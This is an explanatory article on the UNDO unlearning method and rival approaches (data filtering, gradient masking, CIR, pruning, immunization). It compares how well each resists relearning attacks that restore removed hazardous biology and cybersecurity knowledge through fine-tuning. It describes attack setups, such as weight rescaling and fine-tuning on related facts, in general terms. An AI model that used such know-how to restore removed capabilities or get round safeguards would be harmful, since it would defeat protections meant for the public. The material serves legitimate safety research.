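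At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights rather than adding noise. With a noise draw of 0.05, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.323. Shrinking removes 0.48, and the noise adds 0.003. A draw of 0.05 is large, since Xavier initialization gives values between −0.061 and 0.061 for the language model's 320 by 1,280 matrices. Even a weight of 0.05 would lose 0.03 through shrinking, ten times what the noise adds.

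The earlier two-weight model shows how this could slow relearning. Its output is a·b·x, and unlearning has left a at 0 and b at 1. If we ignore the noise, setting α = 0.6 reduces b to 0.4. Distillation then has nothing to correct, because teacher and student both output zero. Under the same attack as before, the product a·b passes 0.5 at step 17, compared with step 6 for the suppressed model and step 31 for the fresh student.

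Shrinking alone destroys no information, though. If β is 0, anyone who knows α can divide every weight by 1 − α and get the teacher back. In a real network, the more lasting changes have to come from distillation, which builds new structure on top of the shrunken weights. An attacker might still gain something by scaling the finished student's weights back up before fine-tuning, but Lee and colleagues do not report trying this.

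Distillation stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one full pass through the pretraining data if that comes sooner. The arithmetic teacher solved 79.5% of addition and subtraction problems, so its student could stop at 75.5%, which is 12 percentage points below the reference model. The language teacher had an English loss of 4.99, so its student could stop at 5.24, which is 5% higher. Because loss is logarithmic, the student's typical probability for the correct English word piece would then be 22% lower than the teacher's.

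### An older trick with a different purpose

The noising step comes from research on image classifiers. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied networks that have to keep learning as new data arrive. Continuing from the existing weights to save compute made the networks worse at classifying new images. In one test, a network trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it reached 51.7% accuracy, while one trained on all of it from random weights reached 56.2%. Ash and Adams closed this gap by multiplying every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adding a little noise before each new round of training. They called this shrink-and-perturb, and UNDO uses it with λ = 1 − α.

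Ash and Adams wanted the network to keep what it had learned. For a simple type of network, they proved that shrinking all the weights never changes its top answer and only lowers its confidence. A small network that the proof doesn't cover lost accuracy only when λ fell below 0.6, and a larger one did so only under extreme shrinking. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) used the method to improve ordinary training on a fixed dataset, with λ = 0.4 for every architecture. UNDO shrinks the weights by the same amount when α = 0.6.

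The same operation can help a model forget because UNDO's student never trains on the correct answers for the forget text. Nothing in its training directly rewards rebuilding the unwanted capability. However, the classifiers tolerated shrinking, which suggests that mild damage may leave a capability largely intact.

Other researchers had already used damage and repair for unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) describes several such methods for image classifiers. One swaps the rows and columns of certain weight matrices. Another replaces the output layer with random weights, then repeatedly adds noise to randomly chosen layers. Both repair the network by fine-tuning it on the retain set. Damage-and-repair methods were also among the entries in the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, which attracted nearly 1,200 teams in 2023. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues,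 2024) found that the best entries outperformed the existing algorithms. Unlike the methods in *MUBox*, UNDO repairs the network using the unlearned teacher's predictions on unlabeled text, so nobody has to sort the repair data.

### How much damage is enough?

To compare different amounts of damage, Lee and colleagues defined a robustness score:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearning only) / (P_data filtering − P_unlearning only)

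P is a model's performance on the unwanted capability after a relearning attack. Suppose an attack brings the unlearned model to 80% on multiplication and division, the data-filtered model to 50% and the UNDO student to 62%. The score is (62 − 80) / (50 − 80), or 0.6. A student that relearns as much as the unlearned model scores 0, and one that relearns as little as the data-filtered model scores 1. The formula also works when P is a loss, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

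The student in this example still solves 62% of the problems after the attack, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the capability is gone. The score also depends on how long the attack lasts. With enough fine-tuning, all three models would learn to multiply, and the score would depend on tiny differences between them.

The main experiment used the MaxEnt teachers from Unlearn-and-Distill. Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β fixed at 0.1 and five random seeds. In both settings, more damage made the student more robust, but distillation took longer.

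In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the training steps, and even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean. In arithmetic, robustness rose more steeply with the first additional steps, yet the students only became meaningfully more robust at α = 0.55 and above. These arithmetic results could both be true if a lightly damaged model takes very few steps to repair, because the low values of α would then all require similarly few steps. At α = 0.6, distillation needed about 20% of the pretraining data in arithmetic and 35% in language.

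A second sweep, in the language setting, combined α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Raising α consistently slowed relearning, while β made little difference. Noise at the full strength of a normal initialization helped somewhat at α = 0.1, where the weights were shrunk only a little. For most other values of α, weaker noise worked about as well or better. In their later tests on hazardous knowledge, Lee and colleagues shrank the weights without adding noise.

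A developer could also spread the noising over several rounds, with some distillation after each. Two rounds at α = 0.37 would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight about as much as one round at 0.6, since 0.63 × 0.63 is 0.40. The team tried such schedules and found informally, without comprehensive testing, that adding all the noise at once made distillation faster for the same gain in robustness.

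These values of α probably won't carry over directly to a larger model. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce W. Lee argues that robust unlearning requires enough damage, but that damage does not guarantee it. Lee expects the amount needed to depend on the model's size, how long it trained and the kind of capability involved. A developer would therefore have to attack each finished student to find out whether α was high enough.

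### Does UNDO need less compute than data filtering?

According to Lee and colleagues, UNDO at its strongest setting matches the robustness of perfect data filtering with 60 to 80% of the compute. They measure compute as the number of training steps divided by the number used to train the data-filtered model. This does not include the compute used to run the teacher during distillation.

For a model with N weights, predicting one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about 4N more, so ordinary training needs about 6N operations per token. Distillation adds a prediction by a teacher of the same size, which raises the total to about 8N, a third more. The table shows the compute relative to training a data-filtered model, which is set to 100, and assumes the same amount of text in every step.

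| Method | Student's training | Teacher's predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Unlearn-and-Distill | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| UNDO at its strongest setting | 60 to 80 | 20 to 27 | 80 to 107 |
| UNDO at about half the robustness | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Counting the teacher's predictions removes most of the saving at the strongest setting. The table excludes the unlearning, which is short enough to ignore, and the work of finding the documents to filter, which could be substantial.

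Equal text per step is a fair assumption for arithmetic, where both pretraining and distillation used 360 sequences per step. The language setting is harder to assess. Lee and colleagues list batch sizes of 400 sequences for pretraining and 240 for distillation, so each distillation step would use less text than the table assumes. But the data-filtered language model skipped the Korean half of the corpus and trained on only one billion tokens. At α = 0.6, which gave a middling level of robustness, the UNDO student needed about 700 million tokens, which is 35% of the full two billion but 70% of what the data-filtered model used. A real dangerous capability would take up a far smaller share of the corpus than Korean did, so filtering it out would save little text, and UNDO's disadvantage from this would mostly disappear.

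The comparison also favours UNDO because its student is allowed to stop at 95% of the teacher's performance, while the data-filtered model trained for its full run. Loss usually falls quickly at the start of training and slowly towards the end, so a data-filtered model that could also stop slightly short of its final performance would need fewer steps, perhaps far fewer.

Training the reference model also takes compute. A developer who already has one can disregard that compute because it has already been used. For someone still planning a model, data filtering would take 100 in the table's units, while training a reference model and then applying UNDO at its strongest setting would take 180 to 207. *Distillation Scaling Laws* reaches a similar conclusion about distillation in general. Ordinary training is the better use of compute if a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one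 student. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation is more efficient, up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student.

UNDO therefore makes most sense when a developer discovers the problem after training. It could also suit a developer who wants to keep the reference model for internal research and release only a version without the capability.

Choosing α by trial and error would take more compute, since each value needs its own distillation run. The developer could save the teacher's probabilities and reuse them, but a full set for two billion tokens, with 256,000 two-byte numbers per token, would take up about a petabyte. Keeping only the largest probabilities would take far less space.

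### What the labeling figure leaves out

UNDO has a clearer advantage in labeling. Lee and colleagues report that it needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while perfect filtering requires a decision about every document. The exact percentage depends on whether one counts tokens or documents. In the language setting, MaxEnt ran for 100 steps with four sequences per step, each at most 2,048 tokens long. That is at most 819,200 tokens, or 0.04% of two billion, and twice that if the forget and retain texts came in separate batches. Counting documents instead gives 400 of the 20 million that the team sampled, or 0.002%.

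These figures cover only the unlearning. A developer also needs labeled text to choose a teacher and to test the student. The team set aside 500,000 tokens each of Korean and English for evaluation. To check for removal, each relearning attack on a language model used about eight million tokens of Korean, roughly ten times as much text as the MaxEnt run needed.

Labels are also harder to get right for some capabilities than for others. A simple program can recognize Korean. For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, Lee and colleagues started with existing collections of forget and retain texts, but most unlearning methods did poorly with them. They suspected that the forget and retain texts differed in many irrelevant ways, which let a method tell them apart without targeting the hazardous knowledge. They then had another language model turn the texts into questions and answers in a uniform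 format, which is work that a percentage of labeled data doesn't measure.

Data filtering doesn't require people to read the whole corpus either, since the classifier Roger proposed would need only the same small labeled set. The 0.01% counts only the examples UNDO needs to get started, whereas the 100% for filtering includes every decision the classifier makes automatically. UNDO's advantage is instead that it doesn't need a classifier that catches nearly all the unwanted text, although its unlearned teacher has to respond correctly to that text.

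### The dispute over the price

Roger liked the idea behind UNDO but found the results underwhelming. He had hoped that about 1% of pretraining compute might be enough to produce a model nearly as robust as one trained on perfectly filtered data. In the published results, even half of that robustness took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. Roger also argued that a developer willing to use half the compute needed for retraining might as well distill into a fresh student, which would be more robust and less risky.

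Bruce W. Lee answered that this trade-off had not existed before. Developers had been able to choose only between unlearning that takes little compute but that fine-tuning quickly reverses, and retraining from scratch. Lee also said the attacks were unusually strong, so a method that scored low in these tests might still give useful protection against a weaker attacker.

The team was surprised that full distillation took about as much compute as pretraining, and suggested two possible reasons. They had kept the temperature at 1, and another value might have made distillation faster. The reference models may also have been undertrained, which would make their pretraining compute a low baseline for comparison.

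The temperature is the less convincing explanation, because *Distillation Scaling Laws* got its best students at a temperature of 1. Raising it could also cause more forgotten facts to leak. Undertraining is more plausible. The language model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the arithmetic model on about a third of a token per parameter. Gemma 2 2B, the public model in the hazardous-knowledge tests, had trained on two trillion tokens, or hundreds per parameter. Much of a run that long goes into small, late improvements, and a student allowed to stop at 95% can skip some of them. But long training could also embed the unwanted capability more deeply, so that removing it takes a higher α and a longer repair.

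Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* also estimates that distilling a pretrained model probably takes less compute than training it did, but does not settle on a figure. It leaves open whether a fifth of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 would be enough to distill an equally good base model from it. Skills from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers, take much less compute to distill if the student starts as the original base model. Starting there would not help to remove knowledge learned in pretraining, because the base model already has it.

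Roger later thought UNDO would be more useful as a trial before a full distillation run, using about 10% of the retraining compute. If the trial student lost important abilities or behaved strangely, the developer could fix the teacher before the full run. It would be encouraging if the trial student was slow to relearn what was unlearned. Fast relearning would be harder to interpret, because it could come from structure left in the old weights, which a fresh student wouldn't have, or from leaks in the teacher's predictions, in which case a fresh student would be affected too.

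### Damaging only some of the weights

UNDO damages all weights by the same proportion, including those that matter only for English or addition, and distillation then has to repair them. Roger guessed that more targeted noise could reach nearly full robustness with 1% of pretraining compute. The team agreed this was a promising direction.

The difficulty is finding the right weights to noise. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2025) compared methods for locating the parts of a language model behind a piece of knowledge. Training only the parts a method picked out made the unlearning much more robust with some methods than with others. Noising the wrong weights would damage useful abilities and leave the hidden capability in place.

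*LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) tested a method that selects influential weights, adds noise and fine-tunes the selected weights, using TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictional authors. Noise consistently improved forgetting, though sometimes only slightly. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, adding noise reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones from 0.084 to 0.072, on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap measures only the model's outputs, so a lower score doesn't show that the model would relearn more slowly.

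Bruce W. Lee expects targeted noise to work best for narrow capabilities that depend on a small part of the network, such as recalling particular facts. A broad capability such as deception is much harder to target. To deceive someone, a model has to keep track of the truth, plausible alternatives and what the other person believes, and many of the weights involved are probably also used for harmless tasks.

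### When a developer already distills

The added cost is small for a company that was going to distill its model anyway. Large models are expensive to run, so companies often use them as teachers for smaller ones. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a 2025 study led by researchers at Apple, lists Google's Gemma and Gemini, the Minitron models and Apple's own models as families in which distillation during pretraining produced more capable models than ordinary training did. It also cites a 2024 report of the opposite result.

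If such a company unlearns the large model just before distilling it, the student's training costs no more than planned. The unlearning is short, and the company had already budgeted for the teacher's predictions. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee describes this as a rare case where economic incentives and safety align.

The company gets the full benefit only if the student starts from fresh weights, and some distilled models don't. The Minitron models, for example, start as pruned copies of a larger model and keep some of its weights. One team member suggested using a noised copy of an existing small model as the student, but that copy might retain the same unwanted capability from its own pretraining.

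Distilling also protects only the student. The large model, usually the more dangerous of the two, keeps the capability in its weights. A company that also wants to release the large model, or to sell the small model in versions with and without the capability, would have to pay for another full distillation.

### The weights that the student keeps

A noised student is also less protected against subliminal learning than one with fresh weights. At α = 0.6, every weight starts at 40% of its value in the teacher, plus a little noise. The proportions between the weights stay almost the same, so the student shares much of the teacher's accidental structure. Distillation could then strengthen parts of the hidden capability that noising had weakened.

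The theorem about subliminal learning does not settle whether such transfer happens here, because UNDO's student starts from a shrunken copy of the finished teacher's weights rather than from the teacher's initial weights. The strongest UNDO students relearned about as slowly as the data-filtered model, so any transfer in those runs must have been slight. At lower values of α, transfer could explain some of the missing robustness.

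Lee and colleagues do not report a test of this. Their attacks measure how quickly a student relearns, but fast relearning could come from structure that survived the noising or from structure the student regained during distillation. To separate the two, researchers could pretrain another reference model from different random weights and unlearn it in the same way. They would then train two identical noised copies of the original teacher on the same text, one to match the original teacher's probabilities and the other to match the new teacher's. If both teachers had forgotten equally well but the copy trained to match the original teacher relearned faster, the likely reason would be the weights it shared with its teacher.

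## Comparison with data filtering and other robust methods

UNDO needs hundreds of times as much training as ordinary unlearning, so it is only worth using if relearning reverses the effects of shorter methods. Lee and colleagues found that it did in small language and arithmetic models. But in a public model with 2 billion parameters, UNDO did about as well as its competitors overall and lost some general knowledge. Other researchers have since reported strong resistance to relearning, either by changing how they train a model or by making edits to the finished weights that take minutes.

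### Tests in the small models

The language and arithmetic comparisons used MaxEnt teachers and fixed UNDO at α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The other methods were GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU without distillation; UNDIAL, which distills edited predictions into the existing weights without damaging them first; and two methods designed specifically to resist relearning.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for the small change to the weights that would most increase the training loss, then updates the model to lower the loss at those changed weights. With an unlearning loss, this should keep the capability suppressed even after an attacker changes the weights slightly.

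Representation noising (RepNoise) combines unlearning with a loss that pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards random noise. This should leave little structure for an attacker's fine-tuning to build on.

Each method has settings that trade keeping the wanted ability against removing the unwanted one, so the team compared a range of models for each method. They tried twelve learning rates for each of the four methods without a special defense, and eight settings each for SAM and RepNoise. For UNDO, they varied how much of the wanted ability the student had to recover. They measured both abilities after 0, 40 and 500 steps of relearning. In the language setting, 40 steps is about 650,000 tokens of Korean and 500 steps is about 8 million.

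Before any attack, models trained with GradDiff and MaxEnt had little of the unwanted capability and kept most of the wanted one, but the unwanted capability returned rapidly once relearning began. SAM and RepNoise also lost much of their effect under the stronger attacks. UNDO resisted relearning better at every attack strength, and its results approached those of data filtering.

UNDIAL's weaker result fits the oracle-matching experiment, in which distillation into intact weights also left the capability easy to recover. But UNDO also trained for far longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the damage step. UNDO's language student processed about 700 million tokens, while the MaxEnt run processed at most 1.6 million. Nobody has tested how SAM or RepNoise would perform with UNDO's compute.

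### Hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B

Korean and multiplication are convenient stand-ins because researchers can train an oracle without them. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and the biology and cybersecurity parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP. Subject experts wrote its four-choice questions, which also cover chemistry, to measure knowledge related to weapons without publishing anything dangerous. To measure general knowledge, the team used two fifths of MMLU, which has four-choice exam questions on many academic subjects. Guessing gives 25% on either benchmark.

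They fine-tuned the unlearned models with attacks that varied in training text, format, length, and learning rate. Some attacks also shrank all the weights by 5% before fine-tuning, a mild version of the damage UNDO itself does. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to these attacks than to the others, so leaving them out would have overstated its robustness. For each method, the team reported the most successful attack. They ran every attack on UNDO, not only those that had worked on its competitors, so that the comparison would not favor it.

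UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, with both MaxEnt and RMU teachers, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88 percentage points on average. Given this loss, its trade-off between keeping general knowledge and forgetting the target knowledge was similar to its competitors' in biology, though none of them was clearly better at both. In cybersecurity, it was only competitive. UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had with the small models.

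The likely reason is that the team could not repair much damage. They set α to 0.25 and used no noise, because the model did not recover from anything stronger:

| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation | Share of above-guessing accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 80% |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked in the small models, Gemma's answers were no better than guesses. At α = 0.25 it kept most of its knowledge, but a setting that low is unlikely to add much robustness, because in the arithmetic experiments students became meaningfully more robust only from α = 0.55.

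Lee and colleagues attribute this to undertraining. They distilled Gemma on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion used in its pretraining, whereas the small models had needed 20% and 35% of their pretraining data at α = 0.6. The same shares for Gemma would be 400 billion and 700 billion tokens. Each Gemma run took about seven hours on one H200, a data-center graphics processor, so even 400 billion tokens would have taken more than a year on one H200, though a large company could spread the work over many processors.

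The team also lacked Gemma's original training text, so they used a mix of educational web pages, Wikipedia, and conversations written by other language models. This mix may have covered MMLU's subjects less well than the original text.

Undertraining is a plausible but untested explanation. A longer run might restore general knowledge and leave the hazardous knowledge hard to relearn, or it might give the student time to regain both. There is also no oracle for Gemma, so nobody knows how much of the relearning came from knowledge left in the weights. No one appears to have published UNDO results for a larger model.

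### Filtering a real training corpus

Lee and colleagues describe precise filtering as impractical at the scale of a commercial training corpus. Two months later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported such filtering for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats.

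Their filter has two stages. For the first, a language model compiled a list of terms that indicate the subject from 24,453 documents about it. Training documents that contain fewer than two of these terms, more than 91% of the corpus, pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and rejects those above a threshold. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 documents. Experts labeled some of these, and a language model labeled the general ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the listed terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

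The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. This attack used about 37 times as much text as Lee and colleagues' attack on Korean, and as many tokens as the whole distillation of Gemma.

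Running the classifier took only 0.83% of the compute used for training. This weakens the case for UNDO, whose supposed main advantage was needing few labels. Filtering still requires a new pretraining run, but UNDO at its strongest setting takes nearly as much compute. The remaining argument for UNDO is that it might remove a capability when a classifier cannot easily recognize its source in the training text.

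Data filtering has limits that would probably also apply to a distilled student. A model that never learned a hazardous fact can still use it if it appears in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, helped against this. But none of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

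The models were also weak by commercial standards. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A more capable model might work out more of the missing material from ordinary biology.

### Confining a capability to chosen weights

Filtering also discards useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of 44% when it catches 98% of the relevant documents, so more than half of what it rejects is harmless. A less strict filter will miss more of the relevant documents, and a large model may learn a lot from the few it misses.

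Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps all the text but controls which weights learn from it. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted capability. Training then treats labeled and unlabeled text differently:

| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | All | Reserved weights only |
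| Labeled as wanted | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model has already been trained to work without them on the wanted text, so it should lose little else.

The method can tolerate missing labels because the reserved weights already predict the unwanted material well, so they receive most of the update from an unlabeled document on the subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units per layer for Spanish, then left some of the Spanish text unlabeled. A filtered model quickly learned Spanish from the stories the filter had missed. Masking kept more of the Spanish out but damaged English somewhat more than filtering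 did.

Before measuring the losses, they trained a correction to the logits so that a model could not appear ignorant of Spanish merely by avoiding Spanish words. A similar problem affects GradDiff, which can get a very high loss just by giving the relevant tokens tiny probabilities.

In a second test, a model with 254 million parameters was trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Masking needed 6% more compute to reach the same performance on other subjects. Retraining the masked model to the biology loss of a normally trained one took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. The figure was 85 million when only biology articles were filtered out, and 92 million when medicine, chemistry and environmental science were filtered out as well. Masking therefore matched the stricter filter without discarding the neighboring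 subjects.

With masking, a developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and release a copy with the reserved weights removed. UNDO also gives a developer two versions, but only after a long distillation. Unlike UNDO, masking can't remove a capability that nobody thought of before training. It is also unproven in large models. Less Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but commercial models are thousands of times larger.

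### Can a short edit remove a capability?

Bruce W. Lee suspects that no method applied after training will be robust while using little compute, though this goes well beyond what the oracle-matching experiment tested. He expects this to hold at least until the largest models are sparse and fully interpretable, because removing a capability means rebuilding structure that many other abilities share. The search for such a method may therefore be misguided, although Lee accepts that suppression using little compute can be enough against a weak attacker.

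To refute this thesis, a method would have to use little compute, keep the model useful, and make it relearn about as slowly as an oracle under a strong attack. Several recent methods that edit a model's existing weights appear to come close to meeting all three conditions.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) argues that ordinary unlearning mostly damages general representations that harmless text also uses. In a small Llama model, the weight update for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France would also weaken the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. An attacker can then repair the shared representations by fine-tuning on other facts from the same field, which also restores the supposedly forgotten facts.

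Suppose three numbers describe each input to a layer. A hazardous fact gives (10, 1, 0) and a harmless one gives (10, 0, 1), and the shared 10 might encode that both are statements about biology. An update computed from the hazardous input changes the layer's response to any input in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs. This product is 101 for the hazardous fact and 100 for the harmless one, so the update changes the layer's response to both almost equally. If we first remove the shared component, the update uses (0, 1, 0), and the products become 1 and 0.

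CIR does this with real activations. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most across the forget text, removes those directions and the average input, and does the same for the gradients. It then computes the weight update from what remains. Unlearning 112 biology facts from Llama-3.1-8B took about four minutes on one GPU. Sondej and Yang stopped once the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%.

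The attack fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and accuracy was measured on the other fifth. In biology, CIR reduced accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best competing method. This ratio is less informative than it sounds, because accuracy can fall by only about 40 points before it reaches the level of guessing, so the competing method must have reduced it by half a point at most.

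Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give more useful figures for the same model, with the same kind of split between training and test facts. They also propose an addition to CIR. It applies the loss that drives unlearning only to minor components, the directions in which activations vary little. Their analysis predicts that an attack of T steps reverses a share of roughly

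1 − exp(−cσ²T)

of the change along a direction with variance σ², where c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one, 50 steps reverse 99% of the first change and 5% of the second.

| Method | Biology: before attack | Biology: after attack | Cybersecurity: before attack | Cybersecurity: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 57.6% | – |
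| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| CIR with minor components | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The last two methods kept MMLU accuracy within a point of the original 65.1%, while RMU lowered it to 45.5% in the biology test and 52.8% in the cybersecurity test. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding the minor-component loss to RMU alone lowered biology accuracy after the attack only from 49.8% to 48.7%.

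A biology score of 26.4% is barely above chance. Since the attacker trained on different facts, even an oracle could hardly have scored much lower. This is good evidence that a short edit can remove individual facts from a model's weights, contrary to a broad version of Lee's thesis.

But the attack did not include the forgotten facts themselves and used a few hundred sentences rather than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. If a change along a minor direction is merely slow to reverse, a longer attack could undo it. In the example above, 5,000 steps would reverse 99% of that change too. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even an unlimited attack could not reliably reconstruct these directions, but their experiments do not test an attack of that length.

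A hundred facts are also far fewer than a field of knowledge contains. At two seconds per fact, even a million facts would take less than a month on one processor, so compute is not the obstacle. Sondej and Yang think the main bottleneck is writing enough good examples of what to forget, which requires experts and creates a dangerous dataset. Nobody knows whether the damage to the model's performance on ordinary text would stay near 0.1% with so many edits. The method assumes that common representations are irrelevant to what it removes. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that this assumption fails for tendencies such as deception, whose representations may be common in ordinary text.

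Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, provide the comparison with an oracle that the CIR experiments lack. Their method, forget-retain pruning, looks for weights that are large and much more active on forget text than on retain text. It sets about 3% of the weights in certain layers to zero. They tested it on TOFU's fictional authors with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned on both the forgotten and the retained facts. A score of 1 means that a model can reproduce the forgotten answers without help:

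| Epochs of relearning | Oracle | Forget-retain pruning | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.999 |

The pruned model recovered nearly as much in five epochs as the oracle learned in ten, so it relearned roughly twice as fast. Pruning therefore resisted relearning far better than RMU but did not fully remove the knowledge. Before the attack, the pruned model scored only 0.405 on a measure of general usefulness, compared with 0.593 for the oracle. TOFU is also a lenient test, because researchers have to insert its facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts are easier to remove than those from pretraining.

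Chen and colleagues also tested pruning on a 14-billion-parameter model, using WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Pruning lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and it was still only 41.7% after an attack, but MMLU accuracy fell by 12 points. The attacker trained only on harmless text, which can be a weak test. On TOFU, a 3-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU scored 0.123 after such an attack and 0.755 when the attacker also had the forgotten facts.

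Another approach makes fine-tuning less effective. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, train a model so that small training steps on harmful text barely improve its predictions. After relearning on just 60 examples, a model with ordinary unlearning scored 63% on WMDP biology, and one with their defense scored 36%. In a separate test with harmful requests, the defended model gave harmful answers 1% of the time after five epochs of fine-tuning, 27% after 20 and 53% after 100. The researchers say their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

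These tests differ too much for a direct ranking:

| Method | Model size | Attacker's training data | Oracle for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 6.9 billion | Up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text | The filtered model approximates one |
| CIR, with or without minor components | 8 billion | Other facts from the same field | None |
| Forget-retain pruning, cybersecurity | 14 billion | Harmless text | None |
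| Forget-retain pruning, fictional authors | 1 billion | Forgotten and retained facts | Yes |

None of the weight-editing methods has met all the conditions for refuting Lee's thesis. CIR comes closest because it is quick and leaves the model almost intact, but it has been tested only on small sets of facts and against an indirect attack. The thesis remains plausible for broad capabilities such as reading Korean, but it looks too pessimistic for separate facts.

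Results from CIR also cast doubt on Lee's belief that robust unlearning requires heavy damage to the model. Across 50 runs, Sondej and Yang found that unlearning lasted if it happened before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, while an attack could usually reverse unlearning that happened later. The two views may each hold for a different kind of method, since UNDO damages the whole network, whereas CIR tries to alter only what is specific to a fact.

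O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered models, unfiltered models and training data, and suggest using them to study unlearning. Someone could apply CIR to the unfiltered model and attack it with the same 300 million tokens that the filtered model withstood. The public training data would also allow a full test of UNDO, which Lee and colleagues could not run on Gemma. At α = 0.6, the shares from the small models imply that this test would need 110 to 190 billion tokens of distillation.
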